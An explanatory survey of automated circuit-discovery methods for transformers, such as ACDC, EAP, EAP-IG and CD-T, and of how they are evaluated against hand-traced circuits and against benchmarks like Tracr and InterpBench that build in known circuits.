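The average mask value is θ. An edge with θ = 0.5 gets a partial value 25% of the time, compared with 9% for an edge with θ = 0.9, so partial values are more common where it is still unclear whether to keep the edge. These values are useful for the same reason as the blends in EAP-IG. If the mask value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gradient equals the total change between removing the edge and keeping it. The method needs so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could not fit it on an 80-gigabyte GPU for their larger models.

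Li and Janson also propose a different replacement for a removed signal, called optimal ablation. They argue that ablation can do damage both by deleting information and by inserting misleading information. To limit the second kind of damage, optimal ablation uses the constant value that harms the model's output least. On the Mary-and-John task, the median component's measured importance under optimal ablation was a third of that under mean ablation. Much of a component's apparent importance may therefore come from the replacement value.

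Researchers can also train masks on desiderata, which are predictions about how patching should change the output, as in work on variable binding.

### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) describes a method that finds a circuit using stored activations from a single run of the model on one prompt, without patching, gradients or counterfactual inputs. The method starts from the final vector at the last position and looks at the vectors that were added together to produce it. If a vector's share of the sum exceeds a threshold, the method keeps the edge between that vector and the sum, then repeats the process from that vector.

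A vector's share depends on how close it is to the sum. For a sum y and one of its terms x,

proximity = the larger of ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖ and 0,

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total proximity of all terms gives the share. If (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), their proximities are 3 and 1 and their shares are 75% and 25%. But if the terms are (3, 2) and (0, −1), which have the same sum, the second gets a share of zero. The method can therefore overlook a component that mainly cancels another's output.

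It also takes each head's attention pattern as given, so the routes show what a head copied from each position but not why it attended there.

Without a counterfactual, the method finds everything that contributed to a prediction, including components that do general work on any text. Ferrando and Voita isolate the task-specific components by comparing the routes found on task prompts with those found on contrasting prompts. In the greater-than task, the important heads stayed much the same when the start year ended in 01. They attribute this to the model still having to find a larger number. The method measures similarity rather than causal effect, so a vector that makes up much of a sum can score highly without affecting the answer.

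### When either of two heads is enough

The methods can disagree even on a very small model. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads, A and B, that each output 1. The MLP layer combines them as

answer = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B).

The answer is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 only if both output 0. Suppose that patching a head changes its output from 1 to 0. Both heads belong to the mechanism, but the methods treat them differently:

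| Method | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0 | 0 |
| ACDC, testing A first | removed | kept |
| ACDC, testing B first | kept | removed |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, input version, five steps | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Information flow routes | 50% | 50% |

When two heads can each produce the answer on their own, patching either one alone has no effect, so ACDC removes whichever it tests first. Removing the second head as well would then change the answer from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit ends up with only one of the two heads, and the search order alone determines which.

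EAP fails because the formula is flat when both heads output 1. The input version of EAP-IG succeeds if both outputs fall together as the prompt moves towards the counterfactual. Across the five steps, the gradient is 1 when both outputs are 0.2 or 0.4, and 0 when they are 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The activation version would also find both heads, since they are in the same layer and it blends a whole layer of heads at once. If the heads were in different layers, it would blend one while the other stayed at 1, and both would score zero.

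Training a mask doesn't favour keeping both heads, since one gives the same answer with a smaller size penalty. Mask values of 0.5 and 0.5 would also give the right answer during training, but a cut-off just above 0.5 would remove both heads. Random masks that are often exactly 0 or 1 discourage such values, because both heads would sometimes be off together. When Conmy and colleagues ran subnetwork probing on their toy model, it found one of the two heads and several parts that weren't needed.

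Restoring heads instead of breaking them would find both, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs only one of its two inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate, and calls it an AND gate when both inputs are necessary. The paper also describes an ADDER gate, where each input contributes separately and can be found by either restoring or breaking. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines restoring and breaking to distinguish the three kinds of gate.

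### Methods in use in 2026

The EAP family remains the usual starting point. CircuitKIT, the software library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, recommends EAP-IG as the default. It lists six methods as tested on several families of models: EAP-IG, EAP, EAP-GP, ACDC, IBCircuit and CD-T. The last two need no counterfactual inputs. IBCircuit learns a mask, while CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and tracks both forward through the model.

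Exact edge patching and the activation version of EAP-IG are in the library's research tier, meaning Seth and colleagues have validated them only for GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task. Subnetwork probing, edge pruning and uniform gradient sampling are not among the library's 13 methods. Researchers may still use them, but they have to get the code elsewhere. Some newer approaches combine the scores of several methods or train one method across many tasks.

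## Comparison with circuits that researchers found by hand

Researchers first tested these methods on behaviours whose circuits people had already traced by hand. They have relied most on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, traced by Wang and colleagues. How Wang and colleagues traced this circuit affects what a good score against it means.

### Tracing the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which changes what one head sends directly to a chosen target while every other head keeps its original output. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. In the steps below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

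1. They patched each head's direct path to the logits. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.
2. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mostly to the right name. To find what directs their attention there, Wang and colleagues patched the paths into their queries. This led to four heads in layers 7 and 8.
3. Those four heads attend to the second "John". Patching the paths into their values led to heads that respond to the repeated name.
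4. Some of these were induction heads. Patching the paths into their keys led to two heads that attend to the previous token.
5. Finally, they disabled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and repeated the first step, which exposed the backup heads.

| Group | Heads | Role when John gives Mary something |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
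| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Send the same signal by attending to the first "John" directly |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
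| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Other experiments supported these roles. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed each signal separately by patching, and found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal,

where a signal is 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model therefore relies more on where the repeated name stood than on which name it was.

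The circuit also helped researchers predict an error. If the model works by finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence about John's gift, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not raise the rate (0.4%).

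The circuit's boundary is less clear. Wang and colleagues kept backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. They also left the MLP layers unexplained. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together left the model unable to do the task.

### The 2023 evaluation of ACDC

Conmy and colleagues used this circuit, along with hand-traced circuits for the greater-than and docstring tasks, to compare ACDC with subnetwork probing and head-importance pruning (HISP). To score the methods as edge classifiers, they needed a list of the true edges, and they had to construct the list for indirect objects themselves. Where Wang and colleagues had linked two groups of heads, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the other. They also added the connections between these heads and the MLP layers.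 The resulting list had 1,041 edges, including MLP connections that the original study had not tested.

They then ran each method over a range of settings. ACDC and subnetwork probing don't produce a single ranking, so each setting gave one circuit and one point on the curve. Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between points pessimistically, which makes the areas conservative. With KL divergence as the objective and counterfactual activations as replacements, the AUROCs were:

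| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |

ACDC also came first on all three tasks when Conmy and colleagues scored components instead of edges. Scoring components might seem fairer to the other two methods, since they select whole components.

The ranking changed with the set-up. On the indirect-object task, using the logit difference as the objective lowered ACDC's score to 0.589 and put HISP first with 0.836. Keeping KL divergence but replacing activations with zeros lowered ACDC's score to 0.539, compared with 0.792 for HISP. On the greater-than task, replacing activations with zeros lowered subnetwork probing's score from 0.806 to 0.163, far worse than random, although the same change helped ACDC on compiled models. The scores in the table above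 therefore apply to particular configurations of the methods, and those for the indirect-object task come from 50 prompts that share one template.

Examining individual circuits reveals the kinds of mistakes that affect the scores. On the greater-than task, one ACDC run kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. However, that circuit has 262 edges, so the run found only about a quarter of them.

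On the indirect object task, one ACDC run found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed, but it missed both negative name movers. A run with a much lower threshold included them, along with several heads outside that list, such as 9.2 and 11.11. With the logit difference as the objective, ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because removing them improves that metric.

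### Later comparisons

Researchers still use these hand-found circuits as references. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, tested CD-T on the same three tasks. In these tests, they tracked how each head's output deviated from its average and scored the head by how much of a later head's output that deviation accounted for. This score measures size and ignores direction, so a head that works against the right answer can rank as highly as one that supports it.

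CD-T reached an average AUROC of 0.97, which isn't comparable with ACDC's scores from 2023 because Hsu and colleagues scored heads rather than edges. CD-T was especially good at finding the negative and backup heads. It ran in seconds, while ACDC often took hours. EAP was about as fast as CD-T but recovered slightly less of the indirect-object and greater-than circuits.

In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) train a mask that selects nodes and labels each one as passing information along or transforming it. On GPT-2, their method recovered four of the eight heads in the hand-traced acronym circuit. Its circuits for this task averaged about 60 nodes, each either an attention head or a single MLP neuron. If all 60 were heads, choosing them at random from GPT-2 Small's 144 would recover 3.3 of the eight on average. Recovering four is therefore much better than chance only if few of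 the selected nodes were heads.

S3martCirc recovered more of the indirect-object circuit than most other methods, but only about as much as plain activation patching. Patching may have done well because Wang and colleagues used it to find that circuit. A method that resembles the original procedure is likely to miss the same parts of the circuit, and the comparison would count those omissions as correct.

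### When the reference is wrong

An apparent false positive may be a component that the researchers missed, as the docstring task shows. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who traced the docstring circuit by hand in a four-layer model, first described eight heads and then noticed that three more helped. Hsu and colleagues tested both versions on prompts that the full model gets right, and accuracy was 54% with the eight heads alone and 66% with all eleven. ACDC had independently found one of the three additional heads, head 1.0.

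Hsu and colleagues nevertheless scored methods against the original eight. Two of those, 0.2 and 0.4, are heads that Conmy and colleagues had dropped from their own reference as irrelevant to these prompts. The circuit that CD-T found contains nine distinct heads, and how good it looks depends on which reference is used:

| Reference | Heads in reference | Found by CD-T | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
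| Original eight heads | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| With the three later additions | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| With the additions, without 0.2 and 0.4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Reference lists can also contain copying errors. The paper's printed list of reference heads for indirect objects has 11.0 where Wang and colleagues have the negative name mover 11.10. This is probably a misprint, but if the scoring used the same list, it penalised methods for finding the correct head.

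Needless edges in a reference do more damage to an AUROC than missing ones. Suppose that a quarter of the 1,041 indirect-object edges play no part in the task. A flawless method would rank the real edges first and scatter the needless ones at random among the rest, so it would score about

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

That is almost exactly what ACDC scored. If the reference had instead missed 300 real edges, a perfect method would lose only about 0.01, because those 300 would be a small fraction of the roughly 31,900 edges labeled false. The omissions would appear mainly as many apparent false positives in any one circuit.

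Comparing circuits with a hand-found one can fail to show which method is better, even when the hand-found list of heads is correct. Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared EAP and EAP-IG and found that both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with the hand-found ones, but EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful to the model.

### Ordinary sentences on which the circuits fail

A circuit found by hand may match the model on average but fail to match it on particular prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such prompts among a million pairs of original and counterfactual inputs per task, using KL divergence to measure faithfulness.

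With counterfactuals that kept the same place and object, the average divergence for indirect objects was 0.59, and 99% of pairs were below 2.49. The divergence was far higher in the worst cases, which were ordinary sentences. In one, Alicia and Steven are at a hospital and Steven gives a kiss to someone. The full model predicts "Alicia", but the circuit predicts "Steven" and makes that name over 200 times as probable as any other word. In all ten of the worst cases listed, the circuit predicted the giver's name.

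Seven of those ten sentences involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they didn't identify any such parts. If they are right, a method would lose points against the reference for correctly including those parts.

The docstring circuit had similar failures. The greater-than circuit performed well, with a maximum divergence of 0.60. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answers were all valid years.

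In a second version of the test, the counterfactual could also differ in place and object, and the average divergence for indirect objects rose to 5.15. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this version because neither the place nor the object plays a role in the explanation by Wang and colleagues. But this version also removes information that the original experiments left intact, so it partly tests a different task. The version with matched places and objects is fairer evidence against the circuit.

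### What the references can still catch

These problems don't cast doubt on the central heads. CD-T, which uses no patching, found all three name movers and both negative name movers in its first pass on the indirect-object task. A method that ranks the name movers near the bottom is wrong about them, even if the reference omits other components. Hsu and colleagues also found that hand-traced circuits were more faithful than circuits of the same size from both CD-T and EAP. A score like 0.163 is therefore a good reason to distrust a configuration, but a gap like the one between 0.869 and 0.823 could easily come from errors in the reference.

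In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested how researchers had grouped heads by role. They swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's output changed, since swapping two heads that do the same job should change it little. They then calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads resemble their own group more than other groups. Across five hand-traced circuits, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. This gives some independent support for the roles assigned to the listed heads, but the test can't reveal heads that the researchers missed.

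Some individual labels look weaker. One head in another model's indirect-object circuit is labeled a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 ordinary texts, it gave the previous token its highest attention only 42% of the time.

The same study found a newer problem with using language models as interpretability researchers. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the heads of a circuit and asked it to work out their roles by experiment. Without running any experiments, the model could already name many of the indirect-object heads and say what they do, presumably because it had seen the published work in training. It wasn't relying on memory alone, since its accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results. With milder scrambling its accuracy barely changed, and they could not tell whether it was recalling the answer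 or inferring it despite the noise.

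## Tests on transformers built to contain a known circuit

Researchers can choose a circuit first and then build a transformer that contains it, which avoids the errors of tracing a reference circuit by hand. One way is to compile a program directly into the transformer's weights.

### From a program to a transformer

Researchers write the programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. An elementwise instruction applies the same function separately to the value at each position, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate instruction moves information between positions, as an attention head does. The "select" step marks which positions each position should read from, and the "aggregate" step averages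 a variable over the marked positions.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". On the input a, x, b, x, it works like this:

| Variable | a | x | b | x | Where the transformer computes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`: 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | First MLP layer |
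| `prevs`: the positions to read from | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | Attention pattern of the second layer's head |
| `frac_prevs`: the average of `is_x` over those positions | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Output of the same head |

At the third position, for example, the head reads the values 0, 1 and 0 and averages them to 1/3.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with a node for each instruction.
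2. Work out which values each variable can take. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Turn each elementwise instruction into an MLP layer and each select-aggregate instruction into an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

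Tracr compiles the proportion program into a transformer with two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP. The program needs an MLP first, but attention comes first in every layer, so the first head does nothing. The second MLP also does nothing. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the token, its position and a constant, one holds `is_x`, and one holds the final proportion. Ordinary attention gives every position some weight, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by a large number (100 by default) to bring the weights on unselected positions close to zero.

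The program determines the circuit. Token identities go from the input to the first MLP layer, which sends `is_x` to the head's values. Positions go directly from the input to the head's queries and keys, and the head's result goes to the output.

### ACDC on two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues tested their methods on this transformer and on a three-layer one that reverses a list. They tried both zeros and counterfactual activations as replacements for removed signals. The AUROCs for edges were:

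| Method | Proportion, zeros | Reversal, zeros | Proportion, counterfactual | Reversal, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.829 | 0.801 | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. It did poorly with counterfactual activations, and on the reversal program it scored 0.2, far below chance. A score this low could mean that ACDC ranked the edges backwards. But because Conmy and colleagues fill the gaps between circuits pessimistically, a method would also score 0.2 if it found a fifth of the true edges with no false positives and could find more only by keeping the whole model.

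Miller and colleagues explain why ACDC went wrong on the proportion program. The edge from the input to the second layer's head carries both tokens and positions, but the head uses only the positions. These are the same for every input, so patching in a counterfactual activation changes nothing the head uses, and ACDC removes the edge. Replacing the activation with zeros instead erases the positions. With no positions to compare, the head spreads its attention evenly and gives the same answer at every position, so ACDC keeps the edge.

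Conmy and colleagues used a reference circuit that includes this edge, which is correct for zero ablation but not for resampling. The correct circuit depended on the ablation even though the program was known. Miller and colleagues made a second reference with only the edges that matter under resampling. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly, although Miller and colleagues had also modified subnetwork probing and HISP to work on edges instead of whole components. ACDC's low scores therefore came from the reference and not from its search.

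Conmy and colleagues say they randomised the position encodings in the counterfactual inputs because ACDC otherwise missed every component that depends only on position. If the scored runs used these randomised encodings, the edge should have mattered, contrary to the explanation above. Most likely, those runs didn't use them.

### Why compiled weights are unrealistic

Compiled transformers are unusually easy to interpret. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses it, so one can read a variable such as `is_x` directly from its dimension. Ordinary models are thought to represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting features share dimensions, which is called superposition. Gupta and colleagues point out that compiled models have no superposition and use only a small part of their activations for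 the task.

Compiled models also compute in unusual ways. Their MLP layers are often lookup tables, and their attention patterns are all-or-nothing. They have no normalisation layers, which rescale each component's input in an ordinary transformer. RASP programs give definite answers, whereas many components in language models only make some tokens more or less likely. A circuit-finding method could rely on these simplifications and then fail on an ordinary model. Lindner and colleagues therefore consider success on compiled models a minimum requirement, not a full validation.

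"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" also tries to make its compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. With the other weights frozen, a single matrix is trained to map the original dimensions to a smaller number while keeping the final output and each layer's output close to the original. For a program that computes proportions, 6 dimensions worked about as well as 14. But compressing a model that sorts numbers changed how it worked. It still sorted almost perfectly, yet its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 means the same direction. The original model marks a number's target position by setting one of several dimensions to 1, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a single quantity. Compiling a program is meant to produce a model whose workings are known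 exactly, and the program no longer describes the compressed model exactly.

### Training a network to follow a program

In InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers from scratch to reproduce the internal steps of a compiled program as well as its answers. Their method builds on interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. It requires a map from each variable in the program to the network components that should compute it.

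In each training step, the method draws two inputs, a base b and a source s, and picks a variable V. It runs the program on b, but with V set to the value it has on s. It runs the network on b too, with the matching components, Π(V), patched from s. The network should give the same output as the program:

interchange loss = sum over b and s of Loss(program on b with V from s, network on b with Π(V) from s).

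For example, the proportion program can be tested with a, x, b, x as the base and x, b, b, b as the source. On the source, `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 0. If the program uses these values while processing the base, it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The network has to produce the same four numbers when the MLP layer matching `is_x` is patched from the source.

This loss never tests components outside the intended circuit, and they may still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which is in the circuit. Suppose that the network adds up its components' outputs, and that they compute

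A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x.

Component A is the circuit. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Patching A from x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program's output when its value comes from x = 4, so the interchange loss is zero. But patching B from x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B is supposed to have no effect on the output.

Strict interchange intervention training adds a penalty for this. It also patches components W that have no counterpart in the program, and requires the output to stay correct:

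strictness loss = sum over b and s of Loss(correct output for b, network on b with W from s).

With squared error, the patch to B would give a loss of (8 − 5)² = 9. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the unpatched network's output with the correct answer. In the main models, the behaviour and interchange losses have a weight of 1, and the strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

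Two measures show whether training has worked. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the network and the program give the same output after the same variable is patched in both. The strict version measures how often patching a component outside the circuit leaves the network's output unchanged. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until both measures reached 100% on validation data.

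The strictness loss doesn't penalize a component outside the circuit for contributing a constant, because replacing the component's output with its output on another input has no effect.

### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench has 86 transformers, 85 of which implement compiled programs. The programs perform tasks such as computing the proportion of "x" so far, removing consecutive duplicates, or checking whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from a separate collection called TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these 85 transformers in their main comparison.

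Compiled models usually have one or two heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues gave the trained networks up to four and assigned the program's heads to randomly chosen heads in the same layer, so that some heads would be outside the circuit. Training each model took one to eight hours on one GPU.

The remaining model does the indirect-object task with a simplified version of the hand-traced circuit. The first step finds the position of the repeated name, the next passes on which name to avoid, and the last raises the logits of all other names. The model has six layers with four heads each, but each step of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer, so the model can't be used to test whether a method finds the right heads within those layers.

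The programs are simple, and many don't need attention. In 8 of the 16 main models, all the components in the circuit have exactly the same measured effect, which suggests that each of these circuits has only one component. The programs in these eight models mostly process each token separately, such as by abbreviating it or judging its sentiment from emojis, and one MLP layer is enough for that. Mueller and colleagues, whose own benchmark includes one model with a known circuit, also describe InterpBench's tasks as relatively simple.

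### Whether the circuits are really there

Gupta and colleagues patched each component with its activations from other inputs and counted how often the output changed. In 14 of the 16 models, no component outside the circuit changed the output more than 1% of the time. In the other two, the highest rates were 4% and 9%. Components in the circuit usually had large effects, and in 11 models every circuit component changed the output in practically every test. In networks trained without the strictness loss, some components outside the circuit had large effects even though the interchange accuracy was 100%.

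The hand-traced circuit in GPT-2 Small looks much less distinct when measured the same way. Components inside it changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for those outside, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, which changed the output 99.9% of the time but isn't part of the hand-traced circuit.

A reference circuit built into a transformer can still contain a component it doesn't need. One of the 16 programs returns its input unchanged, and at least one component in its circuit had no measurable effect, so a method that correctly leaves that component out loses points.

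Mean ablation gave a similar separation between components inside and outside the circuit, but zero ablation did not. In the model that compares the proportions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. In the model for the proportion of "x", the largest effect of any outside component was 43%. In the other 14 models, the largest was about 11%. In the spam-detection model, zeroing the components in the circuit had no effect, while zeroing one outside it changed 10% of outputs.

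The most likely reason is that the strictness loss allows components outside the circuit to output constants, which zero ablation removes. If so, a circuit can be correct under resampling, which the models were trained on, but incomplete under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. They found that most of the components outside the circuit with large zero-ablation effects had small, nearly constant outputs. They don't explain the role of the few that didn't fit this pattern.

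Ablating everything outside the circuit at once is a harder test, and some of the models fail it. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all outside components of the proportion model with their averages, none of its answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct ones. Only 29% were within 0.1 and 84% within 0.25, and these are large errors for a quantity between 0 and 1. The models that output categories retained between 63% and 100% accuracy. Gupta and colleagues attribute the losses to pushing the activations far from their normal range. The training can't have helped, since it patched only one outside component at a time. This matters when researchers use InterpBench models to check whether faithfulness scores misrank circuits, because the correct circuit can itself score poorly.

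### Whether the networks resemble ordinary ones

For the proportion task, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of three models: one compiled, one trained with the strict method, and one trained normally on the correct answers. The KL divergence between weight distributions was 6.87 for the compiled and normal models, and 0.16 for the strictly trained and normal models.

They also ran ACDC on the models at a range of thresholds, replaced the outputs of the components it rejected with their averages, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation with the accuracies of normally trained models was 0.80 for the strictly trained models and 0.57 for the compiled ones. ACDC generally found it harder to recover circuits from the strictly trained models than from the compiled ones, as one would expect if they are less artificial.

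These comparisons show that the trained networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but only by the standard of normally trained models that were just as small and did the same single task. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that the benchmark's models inherit Tracr's lack of normalisation layers. The models also have little superposition, because a network with one simple task has few features to store.

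### How the methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two forms of subnetwork probing, one with masks on components and one with masks on edges. For EAP-IG they cite the activation version by Marks and colleagues. They calculated each method's AUROC for edges on each of the 16 models and compared the methods in pairs. The comparisons with ACDC came out as follows:

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
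|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, counting ties as half. By this measure, ACDC clearly beat EAP and subnetwork probing on components. Its lead over subnetwork probing on edges was small, and the p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after a standard correction for the ten comparisons among the five methods, though Gupta and colleagues count it as significant.

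The paper names a test for unpaired samples, but the p-values must come from a paired test, which compares two methods model by model. The lowest reported value is 0.000031, or 2/65,536, the smallest that a paired signed-rank test on 16 models can give. A paired test can detect a small advantage if it appears on most of the models, which would explain how an effect as small as 0.541 could come with a p-value below 0.05.

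ACDC has a large lead over subnetwork probing when the masks are on components, but the lead nearly disappears when they are on edges. The lead therefore probably comes more from selecting edges than from ACDC's search method.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That is plausible, but a comparison on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference. ACDC did worse than every other method except EAP on the program that checks whether a word's length is odd or even, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

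EAP performed poorly on these models, whose gradients turned out to be very small, possibly because the models were trained to perfect accuracy. The metric used with EAP makes this worse. For classification tasks it was cross-entropy, whose gradient at each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, the gradient at that logit is only −0.001. EAP-IG avoids the problem by also taking gradients at points away from the original activations, where the model is less certain.

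### Does failure here predict failure on large models?

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis. In their view, a method that can't find accurate circuits in these models won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This inference holds only if the cause of the failure is also present in large models, though it sounds reasonable because the InterpBench models are tiny and do only one thing each.

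Some failures on these transformers would occur in any model. For example, subnetwork probing on components can't drop an individual edge between two components it keeps. If EAP failed because gradients are tiny after training to perfect accuracy, its failure is weak evidence about language models, which are uncertain about most of what they predict. In GPT-2 Small, EAP's circuits overlapped heavily with the hand-traced ones. ACDC's failure on Tracr models is even weaker evidence, because the error was in the reference circuit.

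Lindner and colleagues also warn that some methods may depend on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. Gupta and colleagues make a similar allowance for sparse autoencoders, which look for features in a model's activations. They did not test sparse autoencoders on InterpBench because its models are so small and have so few features that the results would be hard to interpret. A method that fails on InterpBench may therefore still work on other models.

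Success on these tests doesn't transfer reliably either. A method can do well on a circuit with one MLP layer and still fail to separate 26 heads from the other 118 in GPT-2 Small. Bayat Makou and colleagues note more generally that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. A poor score on InterpBench is best treated as a reason to look for the cause.

### More programs and more than one task

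Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer's TracrBench (2024) uses language models to generate RASP programs, and InterpBench includes 59 of them. They add more to InterpBench's size than to its difficulty. Many of the programs apply one function to each number separately, such as adding 1, taking the cube root or checking whether the number is prime. Others need information from elsewhere in the input, for example to swap neighbouring numbers or count how many are smaller than the current one.

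Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso addressed a different limitation in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits* (2024). Each InterpBench model has only one task, so a method never has to separate that task's circuit from the circuits for other tasks. In language models, many components are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated functions. Gupta and colleagues say that models with many circuits would make InterpBench more realistic.

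For the 69 models they added after their main comparison, Gupta and colleagues adopted a training method from Anders and Garriga-Alonso. It makes training more stable by adding the three losses together and updating the weights once, instead of updating them separately for each loss. They also changed the strictness loss so that training selects each component outside the circuit with a probability of 50% and patches all the selected ones together. This discourages the network from developing backup components. Nearly all of the added models score above 99.9% on both forms of interchange accuracy, but most fall slightly short of 100%.

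### Known circuits as training data

Tan and colleagues train a circuit-finding method on models whose circuits are known, then use it to predict the circuits of models it hasn't seen. Most methods instead start afresh for every model and task.

One group of researchers needed more examples than InterpBench offered, so they applied its training procedure to 30 more programs from TracrBench. Only eight of the resulting models passed their check, which suggests the procedure doesn't work reliably on new programs. They used 25 models to train their method and choose its settings, and kept 16 for testing. They didn't split related programs between the two sets, so the method couldn't do well just by recognising a variant of a program from training.

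The method is a graph neural network, in which each part of a graph can use information about the parts it is connected to. This could help because the effect of one edge may depend on another edge into the same component. Suppose that two edges carry small changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂. The effect of both together differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately

Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂,

where Q contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's input. For example, if the metric is the product of two signals that both equal 1, lowering either one by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1. Lowering both reduces it by 0.19 rather than 0.2, and the difference is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A method that scores each edge separately misses this term.

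On the 16 test models, the network reached a median AUROC of 0.946 (interquartile range 0.841 to 0.980). Without connections between the parts of the graph, the median was 0.926. Most of the performance therefore came from information about each edge on its own, such as its activations and gradients.

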